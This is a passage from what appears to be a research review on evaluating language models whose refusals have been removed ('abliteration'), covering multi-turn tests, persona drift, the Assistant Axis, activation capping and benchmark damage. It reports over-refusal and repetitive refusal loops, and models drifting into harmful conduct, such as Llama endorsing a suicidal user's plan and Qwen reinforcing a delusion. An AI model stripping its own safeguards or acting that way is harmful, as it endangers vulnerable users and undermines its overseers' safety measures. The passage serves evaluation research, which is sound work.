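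The suite would be useful for testing a matched pair because its rules have little to do with harm; a standard content filter flagged almost none of the replies. The models clearly broke the rules in 10 to 19% of replies to single requests without the policy in the system prompt, and in less than 4% with it. Running both versions of a model with and without the policy would show whether the modified one still declines when its instructions tell it to, an ability Marta needs when a user asks her about satellites.

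### When a refusal leads nowhere

A model that always refuses harmful requests can still handle a conversation badly. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, simulated users who excuse their own bad behaviour. In one example, the user asks why he should care about a theft when the shop has insurance, and the assistant replies that it cannot encourage illegal behaviour. When the user says that nobody was hurt, the assistant repeats the same sentence. The researchers call this refusal looping and say it leads to an "interactional dead end", in which the user escalates or leaves. They recommend following a refusal with something that moves the conversation on, such as acknowledging the user's point of view or suggesting a next step.

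The evidence for the dead end is the researchers' reading of the dialogues. In half the runs, the simulator was told to become angrier at set points whatever the assistant said, so those runs don't show whether the refusals made the users angry. But the example shows a weakness of counting refusals, since each identical reply would earn full marks.

Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, score replies to harmful requests more informatively by recording separately whether a reply refuses, whether it offers an alternative, and whether that alternative is unsafe. If a model offers an alternative to 60 of 100 harmful requests, and 15 of those alternatives are unsafe, its safe-alternative rate is 45%, whether or not it ever refuses. The paper applies these scores to single requests, but researchers could apply them to each turn of a conversation.

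### Scores near the ceiling

Counting refusals is more misleading when a model has almost none left. Suppose researchers make a harmful request at every turn of a ten-turn conversation. The original model's harmful-compliance rate rises from 5% at the first turn to 40% at the tenth, and the modified model's rises from 90% to 95%. The modified model looks more stable, with an increase of 5 points against 35, but only because its rate started at 90% and could rise by at most 10 points.

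Other ways of comparing the numbers give conflicting answers about which model is more stable. The original model at first did not comply in 95 cases, and it later complied in 35 of them, or 37%. The modified model at first did not comply in 10 cases and later complied in 5, or 50%, so by this measure it was less stable. But the original's odds of complying rose about thirteenfold and the modified model's only about twofold, so by odds the modified model looks more stable again. The modified model's change also rests on very few conversations, and some of those 10 cases may have been misunderstandings or incoherent answers rather than refusals.

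The study by Deng and colleagues shows a ceiling effect, although none of its models had its refusals deliberately removed. They measured the share of dialogues with at least one breakdown, such as a refusal loop or contradictory moral advice, both when the simulated user's emotions escalated in stages and when they did not. Escalation raised the share from 79% to 91% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but only from 96.6% to 97.0% for Emotional-llama-8B, a version of the same model further trained on emotional support. With about 300 dialogues in each condition, the number without a breakdown fell from about ten to nine for Emotional-llama-8B. That model had almost no room to get worse, so the small increase does not show that it coped better with escalation.

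Graded scores from the same study showed differences between the two models that a yes-or-no count of breakdowns did not. The GPT-4o judge rated Emotional-llama-8B higher for empathy (6.8 against 6.5 out of 10) but lower for handling ethical risks (6.4 against 6.6). Scores from a second judge, Gemini 2.5, showed almost no difference in empathy but a difference of about half a point in handling ethical risks. A measure of overlap between a model's own replies was also about twice as high for the fine-tuned version.

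Recording the turn of first failure seems to avoid the problem, because it asks when a model fails instead of how often. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses this approach for models that read images and text. It estimates S(t), the share of conversations that get past turn t without a failure, by multiplying one term for each turn:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

Here n is the number of conversations with no failure before that turn, and d is the number that fail at it. If a failure means complying with a harmful request, 100 conversations with the invented original model give S(1) = 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. The modified model gives 1 − 90/100 = 0.10. Researchers could estimate the original model's risk at turn two from 95 conversations, but the modified model's from only ten. Those ten would also be unusual, since something about them kept a model that almost always complies from doing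 so. The modified model would typically first fail at turn one, whatever happened in the other nine turns.

An adaptive test can end before there is much conversation to study. The test by Varshney and colleagues stops the dialogue at the first clear violation, so a model that complied at once would produce one turn of data. With fixed conversations, the original model may show almost no failures. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations written in advance exposed few or no failures in newer models, while conversations that adapted to the model still exposed them. On a fixed test, an original model that almost never fails and a modified version that almost always does could both have scores that barely change from turn to turn.

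Tests of whether a model is too cautious have a similar limit. A model that declines nothing has an over-refusal rate of zero on XSTest, and that rate cannot fall further. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) scores safety and usefulness separately at each turn and examines how much more useful a model becomes after the user explains that a suspicious-looking request is harmless. A model that answered fully the first time would have little room to improve.

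### What a test can still measure

A model that never refuses can still respond to signs that a user is in trouble. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested for this without making any harmful request. They scripted a 21-turn conversation in which a user asks for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and makes five remarks that suggest depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In one version the user makes all five remarks in the last message, and in the other, one every fifth turn. A judge rated the final reply on a five-step scale: no acknowledgement, empathy only, a gentle suggestion to seek support, a firm instruction to seek it, and putting the user's safety before the task.

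All six models responded more weakly when the remarks were spread out. The share of Grok 4.3's replies that did not acknowledge the distress at all rose from 1% to 57%. GPT-5.5 met the standard set by mental health support workers in 59% of conversations when the remarks came together and 3% when they were spread out, while Claude Opus 5 fell only from 97% to 87%. The workers expected nearly the same response in both cases. But the researchers scored only the reply at turn 21, so a model that had suggested help earlier and did not repeat it would also score poorly.

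Researchers should report each step of this scale separately for a modified model. Removing refusals might directly affect the top step, which resembles a refusal because the model must set aside the user's request. A model can acknowledge distress or suggest a doctor without refusing anything.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) scores more parts of a good reply separately. Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and revised a checklist for each. The checklists cover recognising distress, calming the situation, pointing to help and giving safety disclaimers, among other things. Across the 25 tested models, the median share of criteria met was 94.5% for avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% for calming the situation, so the calming score has room to rise or fall. The disclaimer score, the closest of these measures to warning the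 user, has less room to fall because 22 of the models scored between 5% and 11%. If removing refusals made one of those models warn people less, the score could hardly show it.

A refusal count can also reward the wrong behaviour. One model, as its provider serves it, returned nothing in 7.5% of the benchmark's conversations. A test that checked only for harmful answers would pass all of these cases, but DistressBench scores them zero.

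Its results are less useful for tracking change over a conversation, because nearly all of its multi-turn conversations have three turns and the score depends only on the last reply. Clinicians agreed fairly well on the checklist for that reply (a kappa of 0.64), but barely better than chance (about 0.03) when they labelled the same conversations turn by turn. Rein and colleagues therefore withdrew their analysis of decline over turns. Finding the turn at which a modified model stopped detecting distress would first require labels that people can agree on.

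Correcting false beliefs is another behaviour that does not depend on refusing. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* examines 20-turn conversations with a simulated user about subjects such as conspiracies or manic ideas. Two people and a model judge rated each reply for pushback, de-escalation, redirection and referral to help, and for escalation, flattery, harmful advice and reinforcing the delusion. Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench, described in The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, also runs for 20 turns, with a trusting, easily led simulated user. First-failure scoring works better for this kind of behaviour. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) starts from a question the model has answered correctly and records the first turn at which it gives a wrong answer under pressure. Both models in a matched pair would therefore start with no failures,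 and their later turns could be compared.

A character can steer away from harm without leaving the story. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) includes a game villain who must stay threatening and never admit that this is a game, but must de-escalate at once if the player says the safeword "lantern" or gives another clear sign of real distress. The model fails if the villain turns into a polite assistant during an ordinary fight or ignores the safeword. Removing refusals might make the villain more convincing, but that wouldn't show whether he de-escalates when he should. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests models on images and text, gives high marks for recognising a harmful goal and either refusing or redirecting the user with general safety advice, so a model that never refuses could still score well by redirecting.

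Researchers can also score how severe a harmful reply is. Two models might both comply 95% of the time, one with vague remarks and the other with detailed help. SaFeR-Steer rates each reply from −3 to 3, but its first-failure analysis counts anything below 2 as a failure, which treats a slight lapse and a dangerous answer alike. The choice of cut-off can greatly change the failure rate. When GPT-4o had no policy in its system prompt, Varshney and colleagues found clear violations in 9.6% of its replies and clear or borderline violations in 37.6%. For a modified model, the full spread of severity scores would be more useful than a percentage based on either cut-off.

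Unprompted escalation, in which the model itself makes a conversation more harmful, is harder to isolate. CompanionSafe comes closest for companion characters because in many of its settings the simulated user doesn't request harmful content. Some of these settings test whether the companion tries to control or deceive the user, and others test whether it overlooks a sign of crisis. GPT-5.6 Luna was unsafe in only 3.8% of dialogues overall but in 27% of those about infidelity, where a companion might declare its love for someone else. In other settings the user does request harmful content, and the overall score combines both kinds. If a modified model's unsafe rate rose, researchers would need to score the two kinds separately to tell whether the model was granting more harmful requests or treating the user worse. The simulated user also pushes towards the harm in every setting, so a test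 of unprompted escalation would need a user who doesn't.

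## How do unmodified models change over long conversations?

A model's behavior can change over a long conversation even if no one has edited the model. To work out what an edit changed, researchers need to know how far unmodified models drift and in which direction. Models that a user has asked to play a character tend to drift back towards their default assistant persona. In some conversations, though, models drift away from that default persona.

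### Eight characters over a hundred turns

In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters in conversations of 102 turns. The characters included the vampire Lestat, the office manager Michael Scott and the ship's computer HAL 9000. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, ranging from 4 to 49 billion parameters. The researchers also ran each model through the conversations with no character assigned, as a baseline for its default behaviour at every point.

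The conversations were of two types. In persona-directed conversations, an interviewer asked the character about its childhood, its fears or its favourite book. Goal-oriented conversations consisted of everyday requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon. The researchers scripted the user's messages and ran each conversation twice, with the messages in a different order each time. This made 36 conversations per model (eight characters and the baseline, two types, two orders).

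An interview doesn't reveal how a character would respond to a harmful request, because the interviewer never makes one. The researchers therefore took ten opening stretches of each finished conversation, evenly spaced in length from no turns to all 102, and placed each stretch in front of every question from existing tests. They call this dialogue conditioning. For a model f, a character description p, a history hₖ of k turns and a test D, the score is

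M(f, p, hₖ, D) = (1/|D|) × Σ s(f(p, hₖ, x)), summed over every question x in D

Here |D| is the number of questions, f(p, hₖ, x) is the model's reply to one of them, and s is the mark for that reply, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. If Lestat refused 120 of 200 harmful questions with no history and 160 of the same 200 after 102 turns, the score would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 with only the history changed.

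The method saves compute by reusing one conversation for every question. Otherwise, a safety test of 450 questions would need 450 separate conversations of 102 turns. However, the test question abruptly follows talk about something else, so the score gives little information about how a model responds to users who work towards a harmful request gradually.

The models played their characters less well as the conversations went on. A judge model rated the replies within the conversations from 1 to 5 for knowledge, style and staying in character, and all three averages fell. In goal-oriented conversations the fall was statistically significant from about the seventh turn and never reversed. In interviews it became significant only in the last turns. Every conversation fitted within the model's input limit, so the character description was still in the input. Scores fell less for larger models,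 but they fell even for the largest.

As the characters faded, they came to resemble the baseline, which was the same model with no character. Their answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's known traits and towards the baseline's answers. The researchers also used a text-mining tool to find words or combinations of words that distinguished a character's answers from the baseline's. For Gaston, the conceited hunter who pursues Belle, one such pattern was the word "Magnificent", while the baseline's included the combination "As", "an" and "AI". The tool found 41% fewer of these patterns after the full conversation than with no conversation history.

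### What happened to refusals

Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured refusals with XSTest, which mixes harmful questions (how to kill a neighbour) with harmless ones that look similar (how to kill a Python script). With no conversation history, models playing characters refused fewer harmful questions than the baseline and more harmless ones. After a long conversation, they refused more of the harmful questions, matching or exceeding the baseline. When asked about killing someone painfully, Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, at first answered in character. After a 102-turn interview, it flatly refused.

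Over-refusal rose during the interviews and fell during the goal-oriented conversations, where explanations in the baseline's style often replaced refusals. When asked how to stage a massacre for a television show, Gemma 3 27B gave theatrical advice as the witch Mary Sibley at the start of a conversation but refused after 102 turns.

The rise in interviews doesn't fit a simple return to default, because the characters already declined more harmless questions than the baseline did. Some refusals were also in character, and it would be a mistake to count those as lapses into the assistant persona. For example, Gemini, playing the teenager Juno MacGuff, would not give out Minnie Mouse's address because she was not "some Disney character's personal assistant".

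The timing also doesn't fit a simple account well. After the first 11 turns of the interviews, the models already refused more harmful questions, and their answers to the personality questionnaire and to questions about the character's life had shifted. Ratings of the character's own replies didn't fall significantly until much later. Apparently, a character can still sound right to its interviewer after its answers to other kinds of question have changed.

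Some of these results are more reliable than others. One of the researchers rated 250 items by hand, and agreement with the judge had a kappa of 0.65 overall, 0.96 for refusals, 0.44 for questions about the character, and 0.12 for general instructions, which is little better than chance. The refusal findings are therefore well supported. The judge's scores also suggested that characters follow general instructions worse than the baseline at first and catch up as they fade, but that evidence is much weaker. A separate test marked by a program supports part of this finding, because characters were less accurate than the baseline at precise instructions such as using four different conjunctions.

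### Why characters fade, and when they don't

A common explanation is that the character description has less influence as the conversation gets longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) traces this idea to a 2024 experiment that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. If this explanation is right, repeating the description should reduce drift. *AI YOU Town* (2026) reports a similar test, which used the eight characters from *Persistent Personas?* and periodically updated a stored summary of each character. Compared with giving the description only at the start, the updates raised style scores by 0.91 points and knowledge scores by 0.85. The updates could also contain new information from the conversation, so the gain may not come from repetition alone.

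A software fault provided a cleaner test. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated an always-running agent called Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5, that had begun to speak of Paul as someone else. The software supplied the description of Paul only on the first turn of a session, although the conversation stayed in the model's input. When Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault by sending routine automated messages before a human greeting, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong in some way. None of 20 sessions did when the description was present on every turn. One automated message had as much effect as fifteen, which suggests that the problem did not build up gradually.

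The conversation could partly replace the missing description. After a rich exchange with a person, the agent did not treat Paul as a third party in any of 20 sessions. In another ten sessions without the description, the user's greeting did not mention Paul's name. The agent replied normally, but in all ten it said it was Claude when asked who was speaking. This evidence comes from one model whose description was removed, whereas the characters in *Persistent Personas?* faded with their descriptions still in place. It suggests that a test of persona drift should include asking the model directly who it is, as well as rating its tone.

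Some long role-plays show no fading. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped 40 books and scripts partway through and let models play the characters from there, with no one directing the plot. They interviewed the characters at five points in each story about their knowledge, relationships and traits. Average scores were between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the median change from the first interview to the last was zero for all six models.

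The results of *ANIMASK* probably differ from those of *Persistent Personas?* because the characters had different tasks. In *ANIMASK* they stayed inside a story with other characters, and the software kept their goals and memories up to date. They didn't have to answer requests unrelated to the story, such as one for a shortbread recipe. The interviews also tested whether a character could still say who it was, which is easier than speaking like that character in every reply.

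The underlying model affected what the characters did even when their personas stayed intact. At 3,846 decisions, the researchers removed the personality from the prompt but kept the facts of the situation. They then compared the choices made with and without the personality on a scale from giving way to crossing a line by force or deception. In about three-quarters of cases, the character would have accepted the model's own choice. In about one in six, the model held back where the character would have pressed on. Only 7 of the 240 replayed stories ended with a goal achieved, and the most common ending was a standstill. These results suggest that a character can pass tests of persona fidelity and still be more timid than its author wrote it.

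### Sarcastic and cold characters

In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) tested tones of voice instead of fictional people. They made three versions of each of three models. They told one version to be sarcastic and mocking and another to be cold and machine-like, both while still giving sound advice, and gave the third no such instruction. Each version answered the same 100 scripts of 100 user messages, about entertainment, finance, medicine or mental health, which produced 90,000 replies.

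A judge scored each reply from 1 to 7 on five scales. Three applied to sarcasm (harm, negative emotion and inappropriate communication) and two to coldness (empathic language and how human the reply seemed). The researchers took the absolute difference between each score and the uninstructed version's score at the same point in the same script. A shrinking difference means the two versions are converging.

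| Distance from default (points) | Sarcastic, early turns | Sarcastic, late turns | Cold, early turns | Cold, late turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini lost more than half of their sarcasm, while Gemini kept nearly all of it. Coldness faded more slowly, but all three models became warmer and more human-like. Sarcasm faded least in conversations about entertainment, and coldness faded most in conversations about mental health.

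The cold versions moved closer to the default partly because the default itself became less warm. In DeepSeek's cold version, empathic language and human-likeness each rose by 0.82 points over 100 turns, but the average distance from the default shrank by 1.15. The remaining 0.3 points or so must have come from the change in the default. The same calculation gives about 0.3 points for Gemini and 0.2 for GPT-4o mini. Measuring the default only at the first turn would not have revealed this change.

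Some features of the set-up limit the result. The scripted user never reacts to being mocked. Older turns dropped out of the models' input as the conversations grew, so late replies did not reflect the full history. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the scripts, judged the replies, and was also one of the models tested. Its scores as judge correlated strongly with those of five human raters for empathic language (0.97) but only moderately for human-likeness (0.54), so the warming is better established than the change in how human the replies seemed.

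### The Assistant Axis

All of these experiments treat the default assistant as the place where characters end up. Lu and colleagues studied how stable that default is. They worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, using five different instructions for each role. After a judge had removed replies that didn't fit the role, they averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get one vector for each role. They did the same for the model acting as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

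v = (average for the default assistant) − (average of all the role vectors)

Projecting a reply's activations onto this arrow gives a number that is high when the model's internal state resembles its usual state as an assistant. Roles such as evaluator and reviewer score near the high end, while roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan score near the low end.

The researchers then ran 100 conversations in each of four areas, each up to 15 turns long, with a simulated user. The three tested models had no system prompt. They stayed in their usual range when helping with coding or writing, but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations, where the user worked through emotional problems, and in philosophical ones about whether AI is self-aware. This happened whichever of three other models played the user.

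This kind of drift can have serious consequences. In one conversation, Llama first described itself as an assistant but later told a lonely user that it had never met anyone like them. When the user talked about leaving the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea. In another conversation, Qwen encouraged a user who believed they were awakening a conscious machine.

A model low on the axis is more likely to behave badly, but it won't always do so. Lu and colleagues gave the models a role in the first turn and a harmful question in the second, and found a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52) between distance from the assistant and harmful answers. Replies near the assistant end were rarely harmful. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

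To test whether holding a model in place would help, the researchers set a floor τ on its position. At selected layers of the network, they replaced the activations h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis. With v scaled to length 1 and a floor of 10, a position of 7 is 3 too low, so the formula adds three units of v and brings it up to 10. A position of 12 stays as it is. The researchers call this activation capping.

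Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama on prompts that tell the model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. These results come from the best of many settings the researchers tried on the same tests, so the gain might be smaller on new prompts. None of the four ability tests involved playing a character, which is the ability that holding a model close to its assistant persona would be most likely to damage.

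*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) complicates the finding that coding keeps the assistant stable. The study stopped a real coding session of 1,242 user turns at 12 points and asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. Claude chose Python after the real session but answered that it had no preference after meaningless filler of the same length. Of 23 models, 17 shifted by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The shift appeared early and did not grow. A check in September 2026 found a large shift in Claude Opus 5 (1.20 points) and almost none in GPT-6.

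The size of this effect depends heavily on which model scores it. When Ding and colleagues extended the test to 57 sessions and compared judges from five model families, the judges disagreed even about the effect's average direction. Most of the 23 models were also continuing a session that Claude had written. Measures that need no judge, such as counts of hedging phrases, do suggest that how models talk changes somewhat. But expressing a fondness for Python is a much smaller departure than encouraging a suicidal user, and Lu and colleagues' activation measure may not register it.

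### How both kinds of drift fit together

Models playing an assigned character drift towards the assistant persona, while models that start as the assistant drift towards other characters. One explanation for much of both patterns is that models adopt whatever persona suits the current request. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits led to replies near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, questions about the model's inner experience and requests for a particular literary voice led to replies far from it.

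If this account is right, the Lestat persona should fade faster when users keep asking for recipes and travel plans than when they ask about Lestat's childhood, and it does. Lu and colleagues also describe a conversation in which Qwen plays a broker of inside information and readily answers unethical questions. The user then asks for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research. The model's position rises back into the assistant's range, and when the user next asks how to get a fake passport, the model refuses in half of the runs.

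The account doesn't fully explain why the cold characters warmed most in conversations about mental health, the kind that moved Lu and colleagues' models away from the assistant. Reani and colleagues measured each character's distance from an uninstructed model in the same conversation, and that model may have drifted too. By turn 80, a character could therefore be closer to the uninstructed model even though both had moved away from the assistant at turn 1. "Fading into the default" could mean moving toward the assistant at turn 1 or toward the uninstructed model as it drifts, and only a baseline measured throughout the conversation can distinguish the two.

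The other party in a conversation can also change how a model talks. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. Two copies of the same model tended to end up with a style particular to that model, whatever the topic. When different models talked, each shifted the other towards its own style, but unequally. Claude Haiku influenced other models strongly, and GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A language model that plays the user might likewise shift the tested model towards its own style, which would look like persona drift.

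### What a modified model's characters might fade into

If characters fade towards a model's default behaviour, removing or restoring refusals would change what they fade into. In an unmodified model, Lestat fades into an assistant that declines harmful requests. If refusal ablation removed only the refusals, he would still lose his voice and start to write tidy lists, but he would become an assistant that answers everything. If refusals were restored, he would again fade into an assistant that declines harmful requests, or into one more cautious than the original if the restoration went too far.

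This would affect how researchers interpret a comparison. Suppose an original model playing a villain declines 60% of harmful requests with no conversation history and 90% after 102 turns, while its modified version declines 5% both times. The gap has grown from 55 percentage points to 85, although the modified model's refusal rate hasn't changed. Over the same turns, both models may have lost the villain's style and begun writing nearly the same polite prose, which would shrink the difference in their style.

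None of these experiments included a safety-modified model, so the prediction is untested. It assumes that refusing and being the assistant are separable inside the model. Zhong and Li found some support for this in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, where the refusal direction was nearly at right angles to the Assistant Axis (cosine similarities of −0.06 and −0.12). Deleting the refusal direction should therefore leave the Assistant Axis mostly intact. But this measurement in two small models doesn't show how an edited model behaves after a hundred turns.

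In a separate trial, Reani and colleagues told the same three models to be deliberately harmful. Gemini complied in all 100 attempts and GPT-4o mini in none, while DeepSeek's service blocked every attempt before the model could answer. Gemini was also the model whose sarcasm barely faded, so perhaps an abrasive character lasts longer in a model that refuses less by default. Gemini's coldness did fade, which would make sense if the loss of coldness depends on how warm a model is by default and depends little on how readily it refuses. With only three models, which differ in many other ways, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

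The prediction could also fail because refusals help return the model to its assistant persona. After its long interview as Lestat, Gemma answered a question about crack cocaine by saying it was "programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant". In an ongoing conversation, that break in character would come before every later reply. A model that never refuses wouldn't write it, so it might stay in character longer than the original model, even if the edit hadn't made it better at role-play.

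When an unmodified model with no assigned character drifts during an emotional conversation, a practical request may bring it back to its assistant persona, which rarely gives harmful answers. An ablated model might return just as readily, but it would no longer refuse harmful requests.

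## How are refusal-removed models tested now, and what do the tests find?

Testers evaluate refusal-removed models almost entirely with single prompts. They count refusals of harmful requests, measure how much the model's output probabilities have changed on harmless prompts, and run some question-answering benchmarks. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, a community comparison from August 2026, is a fairly thorough example. It tested Google's Gemma 4 12B and twelve modified versions on 400 harmful requests, 100 harmless prompts and 13 benchmark tasks. The tests took about 165 hours on a graphics card, and none required a model to answer a second message.

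### Refusal counts

Searching replies for stock phrases is the easiest way to count refusals, but it wrongly counts a reply as a refusal when the model carries out the request and adds a warning containing one of the phrases. It also counts replies that change the subject or make no sense as compliance.

Abliterlitics checked its keyword count against a model judge, which read each reply in full and counted it as compliance only if it contained what the user had asked for. The keyword count put the harmful-compliance rate 13.3 points below the judge's figure for one modified version and 8.0 points above it for another. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, found that keyword counts over the first 100 tokens agreed with a model judge on average across 42 edited models, but differed from it by a mean of 7.0 points per model, in both directions. Neither comparison used human labels,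 so some of the disagreement may come from the judge's errors.

The error varies from model to model, so it doesn't cancel out in a matched pair. If an edit changed how often a model apologises or adds disclaimers, a keyword count could show a change in refusals even if the model complied as often as before.

Unfinished replies cause a different error. Abliterlitics' judge counted a reply that looped without producing any content as a refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* gave incomplete replies a score of zero, the same as an outright refusal. Both choices avoid overstating harmful compliance, but they can make a model that has broken down look as if it has kept some of its refusals.

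### Exam scores

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) uses a typical set of tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, HellaSwag has the model choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and GSM8K has multi-step school math problems. In many multiple-choice tests, the software selects the listed option to which the model gives the highest probability, so the model doesn't write an answer.

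Removing refusals barely changes a model's MMLU score. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), researchers gave 1,000 MMLU questions to six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. They tested each model unaltered, with its refusal direction removed, and with a random direction removed as a control. Removing the refusal direction changed the score by less than a point in five of the models and lowered Qwen3 32B's from 74.7% to 72.6%, a difference of 21 questions. Removing a random direction changed scores by 0.6 points or less. The researchers limited each answer to four tokens and read only the letter, so the test doesn't show how the edited models write.

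In June 2026, an independent tester examined an abliterated version of Qwen3.5-27B with about 216,000 downloads. It scored 83.78% on MMLU, 0.66 points below the original model's 84.44%. The loss was much larger on TruthfulQA, which asks questions whose popular answer is wrong, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. On the version where the model must pick the single best option, the score fell by 5.75 points to 34.52%. On the version that adds up the probability the model gives to all the correct options, it fell by 6.87 points to 51.39%.

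Lower TruthfulQA scores seem to be one of the more consistent side effects of removing refusals. All twelve modified versions of Gemma 4 12B lost between 1.6 and 17.2 points on TruthfulQA, and Arditi and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in 2024. Nobody has established the cause. Some of the questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models tend to refuse, so the edit may affect those answers more than answers about chemistry or law. Another possibility is that the edit makes a model more inclined to accept common beliefs.

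If removing refusals does make models more accepting of false claims, it could matter in a long role-play, where a user may insist that Marta's oil lamp has always been electric. TruthfulQA doesn't test this, because no user argues with the model. A model that picks a popular myth from a list may still contradict a user who asserts one. Whether removing refusals changes a model's decisions more generally also needs separate evidence.

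### Longer reasoning

Damage is easier to find when the model has to reason at length before it answers. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports typical relative losses of 5 to 30% on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and a set of hard reasoning puzzles. It tested four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before replying. A relative loss of 20% would lower a score from 50% to 40%.

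*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* plausibly explains why GSM8K is sensitive to damage. Each step of a calculation builds on the one before, so a small early disturbance can lead to a wrong answer. MMLU requires choosing a letter, which gives errors much less opportunity to build up.

Some edited models lose little capability. Young ran five tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and programming on 42 edited models with their reasoning switched off. Average scores changed by −4.2 to +0.9 points, and differences of one or two points on a single test were within the noise. The two studies used different models and edits, so the contrast between their results doesn't prove that long reasoning is the cause.

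Some edited models also fail to finish their reasoning. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, the share of incomplete replies from GPT-OSS-20B rose from 2.4% to 39.9% under one version of the edit and to 4.1% under another. The other three models stayed below 3%. The test used harmful requests that the original models refuse. Refusals are short, so an edited model that attempts a full answer is more likely to run out of space. Longer answers don't explain all the incomplete replies, though, because some of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning turned into endless loops or gibberish.

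Abliterlitics also found unfinished answers on harmless material. The original Gemma 4 12B failed to finish 7.6% of 1,319 GSM8K math problems. Eight of the modified versions were within about a percentage point of that rate, but the other four failed to finish between 19.6% and 38.2%. In the worst case, the overall score fell from 82.0% to 53.1%.

When Abliterlitics counted only finished answers, every version scored within 3 points of the original's 88.7%. It concluded that the edits had left mathematical ability largely intact but had made reasoning less stable. This is probably right in part, but the comparison favours models that loop. Models are more likely to get stuck on hard problems, so excluding unfinished answers makes the remaining set easier. The version that left 38.2% of its answers unfinished may therefore have been scored on considerably easier problems than the original.

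The loop rate also depends on the test set-up. In an early run, Abliterlitics placed five worked examples before each problem, and 92% of the answers were empty. The examples had sent the model into loops, and the test software had also cut its reasoning short. Once Abliterlitics removed the examples and fixed the software, most answers were complete. A long conversation puts far more text before each question than five worked examples do, so a loop rate measured on isolated problems may not hold there. It might be higher, or it might be lower, since much of a role-play calls for little reasoning.

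### The "socially lobotomized" dispute

A Reddit user complained that one family of modified models was "socially lobotomized", meaning the edit had damaged their understanding of social situations. Abliterlitics replied that its benchmarks refute the claim. They include a sarcasm test, in which the model picks which of two similar statements is sarcastic, and several commonsense tests, in which it works out who a pronoun refers to or what is likely to happen next in an everyday scene.

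The main argument is based on average losses, which in the clearly damaged versions were 3.8 to 5.5 times as large on academic tests as on these everyday ones. The most damaged version lost 12.0 points on academic tests and 2.6 on everyday ones. In the model family that the Reddit user had complained about, the everyday average changed by less than a point.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because scores on some of the everyday tests barely change when a model is damaged. HellaSwag scores stayed within 1.5 points of the original model's in all twelve versions, including one that had lost 22.4 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder test based on MMLU. A stable HellaSwag score is therefore poor evidence that social understanding has survived.

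The results are less reassuring on the sarcasm test, which Abliterlitics calls the most socially loaded task in the suite. Scores fell in ten of the twelve versions. With only 178 questions, falls of five or six points could be chance, but one version lost 24.7 points and another, from the family that the user had complained about, lost 16.9. Abliterlitics treats the 16.9-point fall as an isolated exception and contrasts it with that version's everyday average, which fell by 0.9 points. That average seems to leave out the sarcasm scores.

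Abliterlitics also argues that social reasoning lies in directions far from the refusal direction, so the edit can't affect it, but the comparison doesn't measure this. Arditi and colleagues were unsure what the refusal direction represents.

None of these tests involves a conversation. Each item contains all the information the model needs, and the model only has to choose an option. If the user in the lighthouse role-play remarks in the twentieth turn that the sea has always been good to his family, the model playing Marta can recognise the bitterness only by connecting the remark with Anton's drowning, and then it has to write a reply. A model could score perfectly on the sarcasm test and still reply cheerfully to that remark.

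The complaint is no better supported than the rebuttal. It is one person's impression, with no matched comparison to the original models and no record of what the modified models did wrong. Some of these models may well be worse to talk to than their originals, but the benchmarks can't show whether they are.

### What the UGI leaderboard measures

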